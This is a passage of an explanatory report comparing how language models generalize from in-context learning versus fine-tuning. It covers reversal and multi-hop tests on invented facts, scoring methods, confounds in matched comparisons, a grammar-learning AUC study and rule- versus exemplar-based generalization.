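# Generalization from in-context learning compared with fine-tuning

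## Two ways to give a model new information

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. People often want a model to use information it did not have before, such as a price list, last week's news, a scheme for sorting letters, or a house style. They can include the information in the text the model receives along with a question, which is *in-context learning*, or they can train the model further on it, which is *fine-tuning* and changes the model itself. A model often draws different conclusions from the same material depending on which method is used, so people choosing between them need to consider what the model will infer in each case.

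A single invented fact can show how both routes work. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to generate a set of fictitious celebrities, and one of the resulting sentences is "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Because neither the woman nor the film exists, the fact cannot have been in a model's earlier training data. If the model reliably answers questions about her, it must have got the answers from what the experimenters supplied.

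### Weights and context

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. After "So long and thanks for", in an example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the remainder spread over everything else. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end and computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole answer $a$, made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, after a text $x$ is therefore a product:

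$$P_\theta(a \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P_\theta(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

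The symbol $x$ stands for the context, the text that the model takes as input when it answers. The context includes the user's question, any earlier conversation, and usually a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the operator places before everything else.

New information can enter the formula only in these two places. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) makes the same distinction between learning from context, which changes the input, and learning in the weights, which changes the model. Documents that a search engine fetches for a model also enter through the input, $x$.

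### The fact as a training example

To fine-tune a model on the Barrington fact, one adds the sentence to a data set and continues training. Before that, a model that receives "Daphne Barrington is the director of" has no reason to favour this title over thousands of others, and it gives "A Journey Through Time" a very low probability. The training algorithm turns this shortfall into a number, the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the sum of $-\log P_\theta$ over the tokens of the example. It then moves every trainable weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) gives the usual form of the step, which in simplified notation is

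$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Training repeats this over many examples and usually passes through the data several times. Berglund and colleagues did not rely on a single wording. They added 30 paraphrases of each fact, all with the name and the description in the original order.

The form of the example matters too. If the sentence goes in as a plain document, the model trains on every token, including the name. One can also write it as a question with an answer ("Which film did Daphne Barrington direct?") and compute the loss only on the answer, with the question as context. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as the normal arrangement for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to respond to requests. Both forms of fine-tuning are *supervised* because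 the data supply the exact text that the model should produce, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own text and receives a reward for good results.

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. For a large model this is expensive, and many experimenters train a low-rank adapter instead, a method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. The adapter leaves such a matrix $\theta_0$, with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so that an input $v$ to that layer gives the output

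$$y = \theta_0 v + \theta_B \theta_A v$$

Here $\theta_B$ has $k$ rows and $r$ columns, $\theta_A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. With $k = d = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the original matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter 65,536. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which $\theta_A$ starts with small random values and $\theta_B$ with zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Training changes only these two matrices. Afterwards one can add their product to $\theta_0$ and discard them. The Barrington fact is then in the weights, as it would be after full fine-tuning, but training has adjusted far fewer numbers to put it there.

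### The fact as a line in a prompt

The other route needs no training. One writes the sentence into the context and puts the question after it:

> Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Who directed "A Journey Through Time"? The director's name is

The model then continues the text. Berglund and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with prompts much like this one, placing three solved examples of the same kind before each question. The prompt affects the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing the text, but leaves its weights unchanged. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the model learned this way is lost when the conversation ends. If the next user asks about Daphne Barrington without supplying the sentence, the model answers without that information.

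The term "in-context learning" was first used more narrowly. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, applied it to GPT-3 performing a task from a written instruction, from one demonstration (*one-shot*), or from as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (*few-shot*). They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it picked up in pretraining. GPT-3's context held only 2,048 tokens. Current models accept hundreds of thousands or more, which allows experiments with much more material. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, joined the documents in a training set, or a large sample of them if the set was very big, and put them in the model's context. They also fine-tuned the model on the same documents,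 which makes it possible to compare the two methods on the same material.

### Questions about Daphne Barrington

The easiest question rephrases the fact, as in "Which film did Daphne Barrington make?" It keeps the order of the training sentence, from the name to the film. Lampinen and colleagues use such rephrasings to check that a model has learned the material at all. If a model fails here, it has not learned the fact, and the experimenter can conclude very little from its failures on harder questions.

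The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" reverses the original training sentence. To a person it is hardly a separate question, but fine-tuned models often fail it. Whether they fail depends on what else is in the training data. If another document mentions that the film's crew still write to Daphne Barrington, their old director, every Christmas, the model could get from the film to her name without reversing the original sentence. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) therefore has a separate category for the *strict reversal*, where no other trained fact leads to the answer.

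A third kind of question requires combining facts from two documents. If a second document states that "A Journey Through Time" won the Silver Lantern, a prize that is also fictitious, the model can be asked which prize Daphne Barrington's film won. Neither document contains the answer alone, and the question leaves out the title that connects them. This is a *multi-hop deduction*. The version in Lampinen and colleagues' data starts from the facts that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, which together imply that dogs are warm-blooded. Every model can already answer that, so they replaced the words with nonsense. The model is told that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, and has to work out that gruds are rony.

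Chaudhry and colleagues use the term *latent generalization* for correctly answering questions whose answers follow from the training data but are not stated in any document. The term covers reversals and deductions but not plain rephrasings, because the data already state those answers.

### Tasks, facts and behaviour

The Barrington sentence states a fact, but people may also want to teach a model a task or a way of behaving. For a task, they can show it labelled examples, such as fifty reviews of "A Journey Through Time", each followed by the word "positive" or "negative". For a way of behaving, an operator might want a chatbot to answer every question with another question, as Daphne Barrington does in a hypothetical set of interviews. The operator can put the interviews in the context, write an instruction into the system prompt, or fine-tune the model on the interviews.

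All of these can be given to a model in context or through fine-tuning, but "what did the model infer?" means something different for each. For the reviews, it means which rule the model took from the labels. Fifty examples are rarely enough to determine that. If every positive review happens to be long, "long means positive" fits the data as well as the intended rule, and only a short positive review will distinguish the two. For the fact, the question means which of the fact's consequences the model can produce. For the interviews, it means how far the behaviour spreads. A model might answer with questions only when someone interviews it about films, or it might also do so when a user wants a recipe. Which of these is correct depends on what the operator wanted. A finding about one kind of material is weak evidence about the others, and papers concluding that either in-context learning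 or fine-tuning generalizes better have often tested only one kind.

The short positive review is also an example of an *out-of-distribution* test item. An item is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training items, as more reviews from the same website would, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a source that differs. The second term means little unless the difference is specified. The items might differ in length or subject (restaurant reviews instead of film reviews), for example, so out-of-distribution accuracy can mean quite different things in different papers. Chaudhry and colleagues gave their model extra training in reasoning about one set of facts, and their out-of-distribution questions concern a second set, which the model had learned without this extra training.

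### Two ways of scoring an answer

Suppose the question is who directed the film. An experimenter can score the model without having it generate text, by using the product formula above to compute the probability $P_\theta(a \mid x)$ of each answer in a fixed list. The model is counted as correct if the right name has the highest probability. Lampinen and colleagues use this method. For the celebrity data, they compare the correct name with three others from the same set, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

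This method puts long names at a disadvantage, because each additional token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Some names are also more likely than others whatever the question, and fine-tuning may well add to this, since it can make a name more probable everywhere without tying it to the film. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, describe a standard correction for each problem. The first divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by the number of characters in the answer, and the second subtracts the logarithm of the answer's probability when the question is absent.

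They also distinguish formats that list the candidate answers in the prompt from formats that don't. This is important for reversals because a list that contains "Daphne Barrington" gives the model her name, and the model could then work forwards from the name to the film, the direction in which it was trained. Lampinen and colleagues keep the candidates out of the prompt.

The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then grade the text. This is a harder test and closer to how people use models. If the model gives "Daphne Barrington" a probability of 0.002 and each of three rival names 0.0005, it passes the fixed-answer test comfortably, but it will almost always write something else when asked to write freely.

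Grading is difficult because a correct answer can take many forms. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) observe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the same kind of system being tested. Berglund and colleagues required an exact match with the expected words, which suits names better than descriptions. When a question has several right answers, Chaudhry and colleagues ask the model for all of them, then measure how much of its list is correct and how many of the right answers it includes.

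Many companies that sell access to a model do not reveal its probabilities, so experimenters can score only its written answers. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, uses probabilities for models with public weights and written answers for the rest. If an experimenter scored a fine-tuned model one way and a prompted model the other, they could not tell whether a difference in results came from learning or from scoring.

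Neither method directly measures what a model has inferred. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their experiment might have made an inference and still not produce it when asked, because models are trained to predict what people would write. "The model infers" is best taken as shorthand for a change in the probabilities of its answers.

This report starts with the conditions for a fair comparison, because an unfair one can't reliably show whether to put information in the context or the weights. It then covers labelled examples, including the patterns each method picks up from them, how many examples it needs, and its cost. Next it covers new facts, treating reversal and deduction separately, followed by persona and behaviour, and how firmly a model holds information from either source. The last part covers how to get a model to make the same inferences from its weights that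 it makes in context. One can write those inferences into the training data, train the model to answer as if the context were present (*context distillation*), or have it reason over its stored facts before it answers.

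## How to make the comparison fair

Suppose someone fine-tunes a small model on fifty labelled film reviews, puts the same fifty reviews in the context of a model hundreds of times larger, and tests both on restaurant reviews. If the larger model does better, we can't tell whether the reason is in-context learning or the model's size. A *matched comparison* uses the same model and the same data for both methods, with each method at its best settings. The first large studies did not use matched comparisons, and the advantage they reported for in-context learning mostly disappeared in a later matched comparison.

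### Large prompted models against small fine-tuned ones

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters (weights). Most of the fine-tuned models learned from the whole training set of SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The prompted models had one or four SQuAD examples in their context. Every model then answered questions from SQuAD and 15 other datasets, whose sources ranged from Amazon reviews to medical articles. The score was F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

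Models that do well on SQuAD tend to do well elsewhere too. To allow for this, Awadalla and colleagues fitted a trend line $\beta$ to the fully fine-tuned models and measured how far each model $f$ lay above it:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{OOD}(f) - \beta(\text{ID}(f))$$

Here $\text{ID}(f)$ is the model's score on SQuAD and $\text{OOD}(f)$ is its average score on the other 15 datasets. The prompted models lay well above the line, and Awadalla and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is more robust to a change of data.

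For a given score on the other datasets, a model with a lower SQuAD score sits higher above the line. The fine-tuned model that did best on SQuAD scored about the same on the other datasets as the best prompted model, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. These results give no reason to prefer prompting if the goal is just correct answers. The comparison can also depend on which dataset supplies the in-distribution test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared image classifiers trained on two different datasets and reached contradictory conclusions depending on which of the two supplied that test. The fine-tuned question-answering models were trained on SQuAD, while the prompted ones had seen at most four examples from it.

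That difference in data may explain part of the result. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose. Prompting may have looked robust partly because four examples are too few to specialise a model. If so, light fine-tuning would have the same advantage.

Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, made a similar comparison with labelled examples. One of their tasks was MNLI, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 had 16 MNLI examples in its context. BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller models, had fine-tuned on the full training set. The out-of-distribution test was HANS, a challenge set for models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. ("The director thanked the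 actor" doesn't entail "The actor thanked the director", though the words are the same.)

RoBERTa scored 89.1 percent on MNLI and 77.1 on HANS, a drop of 12.0 points. GPT-3 scored 77.6 and 75.3, a drop of 2.3. Si and colleagues took the smaller drop as evidence of better generalization, but RoBERTa still got more of the HANS items right. Random guessing would show an even smaller drop, because it would be about equally inaccurate on both datasets. Another pair of datasets, QQP and PAWS, tests whether two questions or sentences are paraphrases. On PAWS, the challenge set, GPT-3 was more accurate, scoring 73.7 percent against 39.5 for RoBERTa.

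Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and that the largest model Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned had 1.5 billion. Mosbach and colleagues accepted the 2022 results as findings about those particular models. To compare the methods themselves, they ran fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same models.

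### The same model on both sides

Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of OPT, a family of openly available models that share their pretraining data, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model received 16 examples, either in its context or as fine-tuning data. The examples came from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller dataset of the same kind. They removed MNLI's neutral items so that both datasets had two labels, and they repeated every run with 10 different random draws of examples, or *seeds*. Fine-tuning lasted 40 epochs, or passes through the data. In both conditions, the model's answer was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability.

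The out-of-distribution test was the part of HANS that targets shared words, where guessing scores 50 percent. The table shows the average HANS score after fine-tuning minus the average score with the examples in context, in percentage points, for the five larger model sizes. A positive number means fine-tuning scored higher. The column headings also show which items were used to choose the version of the fine-tuned model included in the average.

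| Model size | RTE, chosen on RTE | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen on MNLI | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

The columns chosen on RTE and MNLI give the cleaner comparison. Fine-tuning leads by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and the two methods perform about equally at 30 billion. In-context learning does not do significantly better at any size. With Pythia, another model family, fine-tuning on RTE leads by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 at 12 billion.

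The same experiment can reproduce the earlier finding if one deliberately compares models of different sizes. With neither method changed, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beats the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter model, which is about as big as RoBERTa, by 9 points with RTE examples and by 7 with MNLI.

These results are weaker evidence for fine-tuning than they may look. Most of the prompted models scored near 50 percent on HANS, so fine-tuning's leads in the middle of the table come from sizes at which OPT could hardly use the examples in its context. Even the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only 60.5 percent when prompted with RTE examples and 56.7 percent with MNLI examples. OPT dates from 2022, and current models are far better at using such examples, so the size of the lead probably doesn't carry over to them. Mosbach and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning beat in-context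 learning at 30 billion parameters both in and out of domain. Their matched figures don't support that when the checkpoint is chosen using in-domain items. The two methods are then level on HANS, and fine-tuning is 1 point ahead on RTE's own items and 6 points behind on MNLI's.

The paraphrase task provided very little information, because only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat the QQP baseline of always giving the more common label. The same baseline scores 71.8 percent on PAWS, only 1.9 points below GPT-3's 73.7 percent.

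For the results in the table, the two conditions deliberately used different formats. The fine-tuned models saw the two sentences followed only by a question mark, while the prompted models saw a fuller format that spelled out the question and the possible answers. It would be odd to insist on identical wording, because a format that suits training may be a poor prompt.

 Each method should get the format that works best for it, and the experimenter should choose both formats with the same care.

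### Choosing the checkpoint

Fine-tuning produces a series of *checkpoints*, versions of the weights saved at different moments in training, and the experimenter has to pick one. Mosbach and colleagues picked the checkpoint that scored best on ordinary RTE or MNLI items, and also tried the one that scored best on HANS. At 30 billion parameters, this choice alone moved the result from −2 to 6 points with RTE and from 0 to 10 with MNLI.

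HANS scores varied widely during training. If a model's score moves between 52 and 68 percent, the best checkpoint scores 68, partly by luck. Using the same items to choose the checkpoint and report its score therefore inflates the result. The prompted model has only one set of weights, so there are no checkpoints to choose from. Choosing by HANS score also meant accepting weaker performance on MNLI itself, where the 30-billion checkpoints that did best on HANS were 10 points behind in-context learning.

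Choosing checkpoints by out-of-distribution score can still be legitimate. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS items were enough to tell good checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model from bad ones. Scores on those 50 items had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. A user might well have 50 labelled items of the kind they care about. If the fine-tuned model is selected using such items, they should also be available for the prompted model, for instance to choose between prompt formats, and the final score should come from other items.

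### Strings from an invented grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, set three requirements for a fair comparison. First, the task needs a precise definition, including what counts as in-distribution, and the test items must not have appeared in the pretraining data. Second, both methods need equal data and their best settings. Third, the score must measure the same thing for both methods. In their view, Mosbach and colleagues only partly met the first two requirements and did not meet the third.

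To meet all three, they made up languages. A *grammar* here is a set of rules for replacing symbols until only digits remain. In the main grammar, nearly every symbol has two possible replacements, each with probability one half. These are the lowest rules:

- A10 becomes 3 1 or 1 2 3
- A11 becomes 6 5 or 6 4 5
- A12 becomes 9 8 7 or 8 7

One level up, A15 becomes either A11 A12 A10 or A12 A10 A11. If we take the first option and expand A11 to 6 5, A12 to 9 8 7 and A10 to 3 1, we get the block 6598731. A full string contains several blocks like this. The model gets only these strings and has to learn the rules from them.

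Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They either fine-tuned each model on 1 to 1,024 strings for up to 50 epochs, or placed the strings in its context with separators between them, repeating the whole list up to 16 times. For each method, they reported the best epoch or number of repetitions. They did not search over learning rates or batch sizes, so the settings were only partly optimized. Using the same data also does not equalize computation, because fine-tuning needs it before use, while in-context learning needs it for every question.

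### The AUC score

Ghosh and colleagues reject the obvious score for this comparison, the average per-token loss on new strings from the language. A model's loss depends on its prompt and weights, which differ between the two methods, as well as on what it has learned about the grammar. The researchers also found that, as models saw more examples, the loss fell even on some invalid strings.

Their alternative uses pairs. They took valid strings and made near-misses by adding, deleting or replacing one digit. A model that knows the grammar should give the valid strings lower loss. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of valid and invalid pairs that the model puts in the right order, with a tie counting as half:

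$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|V||N|} \sum_{v \in V} \sum_{n \in N} \left( \mathbf{1}[\mathcal{L}(v) < \mathcal{L}(n)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathcal{L}(n)] \right)$$

$V$ is the set of valid strings, $N$ the set of near-misses, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

Six short strings are enough for a worked example, which treats A15 as the whole language. Each string below either follows A15's rules or is one edit away from following them, and the losses are made up.

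| String | Status | Loss, in context | Loss, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6598731 | valid | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 64587123 | valid | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 8712365 | valid | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6598732 | last digit replaced | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 6458123 | a 7 deleted | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 87123465 | a 4 added | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Three valid strings and three near-misses make nine pairs. In context, the valid strings with losses of 0.8 and 1.0 have lower losses than all three near-misses, which gives six correct pairs. The valid string with a loss of 1.5 has a lower loss than two near-misses but not the one at 1.2, which gives two more. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. After fine-tuning, every valid string has a lower loss than every near-miss, so the AUC is 1. Fine-tuning therefore does better on AUC but worse on average loss, which is about 2.1 on valid strings compared with 1.1 in context. Adding the same amount to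 every loss in a column would leave its AUC unchanged.

Editing a valid string to make an invalid near-miss can produce another valid string. For example, deleting the 4 from 64587123 gives 6587123, which is still valid. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used a program to check whether the grammar could have produced each edited string.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, take the opposite view of loss. They measure both methods by the number of bits each saves on held-out text, compared with the original model with no context:

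$$\Gamma = \log_2 \frac{p(Q \mid D)}{p_0(Q)}$$

$Q$ is the held-out text, $D$ the data, $p$ the prediction after the model receives $D$ in context or through fine-tuning, and $p_0$ the original prediction. Chlon and Huang prove that the expected saving in bits equals the information stored about $Q$, plus a correction to the model's general expectations, minus the stored information that the model fails to use. The correction can save bits even when the data carry no information about the particular text. For example, a model that learns only that strings consist of digits will better predict both valid strings and near-misses.

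AUC is a better measure than loss of whether the model has learned the grammar, because a model can lower its loss without learning any of the rules. Loss is still a good measure of which method predicts new text better.

### Results on valid and changed grammars

After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, all 18 models reached an AUC above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in context, the most that every model could fit, the average AUC by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures aren't directly comparable because fine-tuning used at least 16 times as many strings. With equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew with the number of strings, though in-context learning came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

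In-context learning also depended more than fine-tuning on which symbols were used. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that models rarely meet in pretraining, in-context scores fell much more than fine-tuned ones. Even where the two methods scored alike, they differed in which strings they handled well. The correlation between their losses was positive but below 0.8, and tended to fall as the number of examples increased.

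The median best epoch was 7.5 for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3, so a study that stopped after five epochs would have underrated fine-tuning, especially for Llama 3. Ghosh and colleagues make this criticism of *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, which used one epoch, and of Awadalla and colleagues, who used two to five. The problem seems less serious for Awadalla and colleagues, because two passes through SQuAD's tens of thousands of questions involve thousands of weight updates, whereas 40 passes through 16 examples, as in the OPT experiment, involve only a few dozen.

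For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed the grammar one rule at a time, up to five rules, without giving the models any new examples. The first change turned 1 2 3 into 1 3 2. The fourth and fifth changes are printed as identical to the original rules, presumably by mistake. Fine-tuning and in-context learning scored almost equally on the changed languages, and both did well only on the one closest to the original.

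In HANS, the rule that the model should have learned still gives the right answers, and only a shortcut fails. In the changed grammars, the rule itself is different, so a model that has perfectly learned that 1 is followed by 2 3 should assign 1 3 2 a low probability. Equally low scores on the distant languages may therefore show that both methods taught the old rule, and may be weak evidence of how well the model would apply that rule to unfamiliar cases under either method.

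The natural-language result was different. On MNLI, fine-tuning beat in-context learning both within the same genre and on new genres, which Ghosh and colleagues treated as out-of-distribution. They attributed the disagreement to badly defined natural datasets, where a new genre may not be a new task. That is plausible because entailment works the same way in a novel as in a travel guide, so an advantage in one could easily carry over to the other.

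They also suspect *contamination*, meaning that some models had already seen the test items in pretraining. Their evidence is that Qwen-2.5-7B, released in 2024, did much better than other models on MNLI, which dates from 2018. That evidence is weak. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that large parts of MNLI overlapped with pretraining text under loose criteria, but that the overlap had no effect on scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, searched the public pretraining data of the OLMo models and found 21 percent of MNLI premises but very few of the longer hypotheses. Models kept a good deal of their MNLI accuracy even with every noun removed, which was explained by superficial cues in the hypotheses rather than prior exposure. Neither study tested Qwen-2.5-7B, so the suspicion could still be right. But Qwen did well with both methods, and contamination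 that helps both doesn't explain why fine-tuning did better.

Ghosh and colleagues found the two methods equal on changed grammars, but recommend in-context learning for such cases because it leaves the weights alone. They argue that the model then keeps its general understanding of language, while fine-tuning specialises it for no gain. This is a sensible way to break a tie, but their experiment did not measure general understanding. If specialisation had harmed performance on the changed grammars, fine-tuning should have scored lower there, and it didn't. Fine-tuning could still harm other abilities, but testing that would require unrelated tasks before and after training. On MNLI, fine-tuning did better across genres, so following the recommendation would have meant choosing the worse method.

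### A checklist of confounds

Prompt format usually gets too little attention, even though a comparison that uses only one format could favour in-context learning or fine-tuning by accident. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt, trying 30 alternatives. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 33 to 79 percent. All of these gaps are larger than any difference between methods in the OPT table.

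Raw accuracy can also mislead because a prompted model may favor one label. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87 percent of them. It kept 22 percent of its above-chance performance by raw accuracy, but 49 percent after they subtracted each label's average score, which removes a constant preference. Fine-tuning may correct such a preference as a side effect, and raw accuracy would then overstate how much the model learned about the task.

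The table can serve for planning a comparison or for reading someone else's.

| Confound | How it shows in a result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | The winner changes when both methods use the same model | Run both methods at every size and compare within each size |
| Data | One method had a handful of examples and the other a full training set | Give both the same examples and vary the number |
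| Epochs | The fine-tuned score is still rising when training stops, or the model fails on its own training items | Train until a held-out score levels off, and report the number of updates |
| Prompt format | A new separator or wording reverses the ranking | Try several formats, choose on separate items and report the spread |
| Contamination | A model does well before it has seen any examples, then drops on newly written items of equal difficulty | Use new or invented material, as experiments on invented facts do |
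| Checkpoint choice | Fine-tuning's lead shrinks when in-distribution items choose the checkpoint | Keep the items for choosing apart from the items for scoring, and let both methods use them |
| Metric | The method with the smaller drop also has the lower out-of-distribution score, or loss and AUC disagree | Report both raw scores, check for a favoured label and add a second measure |

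## Which patterns each method learns from labelled examples

A prompted model and a fine-tuned model might both label 95 percent of new film reviews correctly, even if one has learned to judge the reviewer's opinion and the other only the review's length. Testing both on short positive reviews would show the difference, because the model that relies on length would label them negative. Ghosh and colleagues found that the two methods' losses became less correlated as the number of examples grew, which is a reason to look for such differences.

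### The partial-exposure test

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses a test from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021). Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths based the test on experiments with people. The learner sees objects that each have two features and a nonsense label, then has to label the one combination of features missing from the examples.

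| Object | Label | What it shares with a green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Purple circle | fep | Shape |
| Purple diamond | fep | Nothing |
| Green diamond | dax | Colour |
| Green circle | Test item | |

Colour alone explains all three labels. *Rule-based* generalization uses the fewest features that explain the examples, so it labels the green circle a dax. *Exemplar-based* generalization compares the new object with the known ones on every feature. The green circle is as similar to the purple circle as to the green diamond, so an exemplar-based learner should answer "fep" and "dax" equally often.

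An even split could also come from a learner that uses rules but finds shape easier to notice than colour. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore added two control conditions. If the purple diamond is left out, colour and shape predict the labels equally well, and the answers show which feature the learner prefers. If the purple circle is left out instead, the learner has never seen a circle, and both kinds of learner should answer "dax". The measure of exemplar bias is a difference in accuracy on the green circle:

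$$\text{exemplar bias} = \text{accuracy without the purple circle} - \text{accuracy with all three objects}$$

A rule-based learner performs equally well whether or not it has seen the purple circle. An exemplar-based learner performs worse after seeing it, even though the example is correctly labelled.

### Small transformers and language models

Chan and colleagues first trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial stimuli. Each stimulus was a list of 64 numbers, half for each feature, so neither feature was easier to learn. To test learning in the weights, they trained a model on the three combinations with fixed labels and put nothing useful in its context. To test learning from context, they trained a model on sequences whose labels changed at random, so it had to get the labels from the context. They then showed it the three combinations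 in context. A third label with its own examples let them distinguish an even split from guessing.

The models always followed the rule when generalizing from information stored in their weights, but when generalizing from context they split evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. When Chan and colleagues trained a model on sequences that required the rule, it learned to use rules from context too.

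These models were trained from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text, so this is not a result about fine-tuning. Training also does not always produce rules; the ordinary neural networks that Dasgupta and colleagues trained were largely exemplar-based.

Chan and colleagues then gave language models the same test in words, with colours and shapes as the features. A model with 70 billion parameters preferred colour in the control condition, so they measured how far its answers moved when the examples favoured one feature. The answers moved towards the rule, whether it was about colour or shape. The effect was weaker at 7 billion parameters and almost absent at 1 billion. Making the small transformers larger had no such effect, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the structure of language leads large models to favour rules. They did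 not test learning in the weights of language models, which would have required control over the training data.

The question still matters for larger and newer models. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying a nearby example gives one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the models preferred the copied answer.

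### Rules of grammar

Even a model that uses rules in context may use the wrong one. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) showed models eight examples of statements turned into questions. A simple statement such as "The director has thanked the critic" has one auxiliary verb, "has", which moves to the front. The examples fit both "move the main auxiliary" and "move the first auxiliary". The two rules give different questions for a sentence like "The director who has won a prize hasn't made a film", where the main auxiliary is "hasn't" but "has" comes first.

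Most of the ten models did well on new simple sentences. On sentences where the rules led to different answers, their accuracy varied widely, and model size did not explain the differences. Models whose pretraining included a lot of computer code tended to do better.

Most of the errors came from a third rule, "move the auxiliary without a *not*", which the experiment wasn't designed to catch and nothing in the examples supported. In the sentence about the director, this rule picks the same word as "move the first auxiliary", so the score alone can't distinguish them. Mueller and colleagues found the third rule by reading the wrong answers, which is worth doing whenever a tester has thought of only two rules.

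They also gave the models eight MNLI examples and tested them on HANS. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 97 percent of the items where the first sentence entails the second, but on only 64 percent of the others. It rejected 94 percent of the false entailments based on shared words, but only about half of those in which the second sentence appears whole inside the first ("The actor near the doctor danced" doesn't entail "The doctor danced"). GPT-4 was probably using a shortcut, because a constant preference for answering "yes" would have affected both kinds of false entailment.

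Asking models to write a grammatical analysis before answering often lowered accuracy. Llama 2's accuracy on false entailments fell from 68 to 51 percent, though CodeLlama's rose from 69 to 79 percent. Mueller and colleagues' results show that models don't always learn the intended rule from examples in context. They did not fine-tune any of these models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would have worked better.

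### Patterns hidden in the examples

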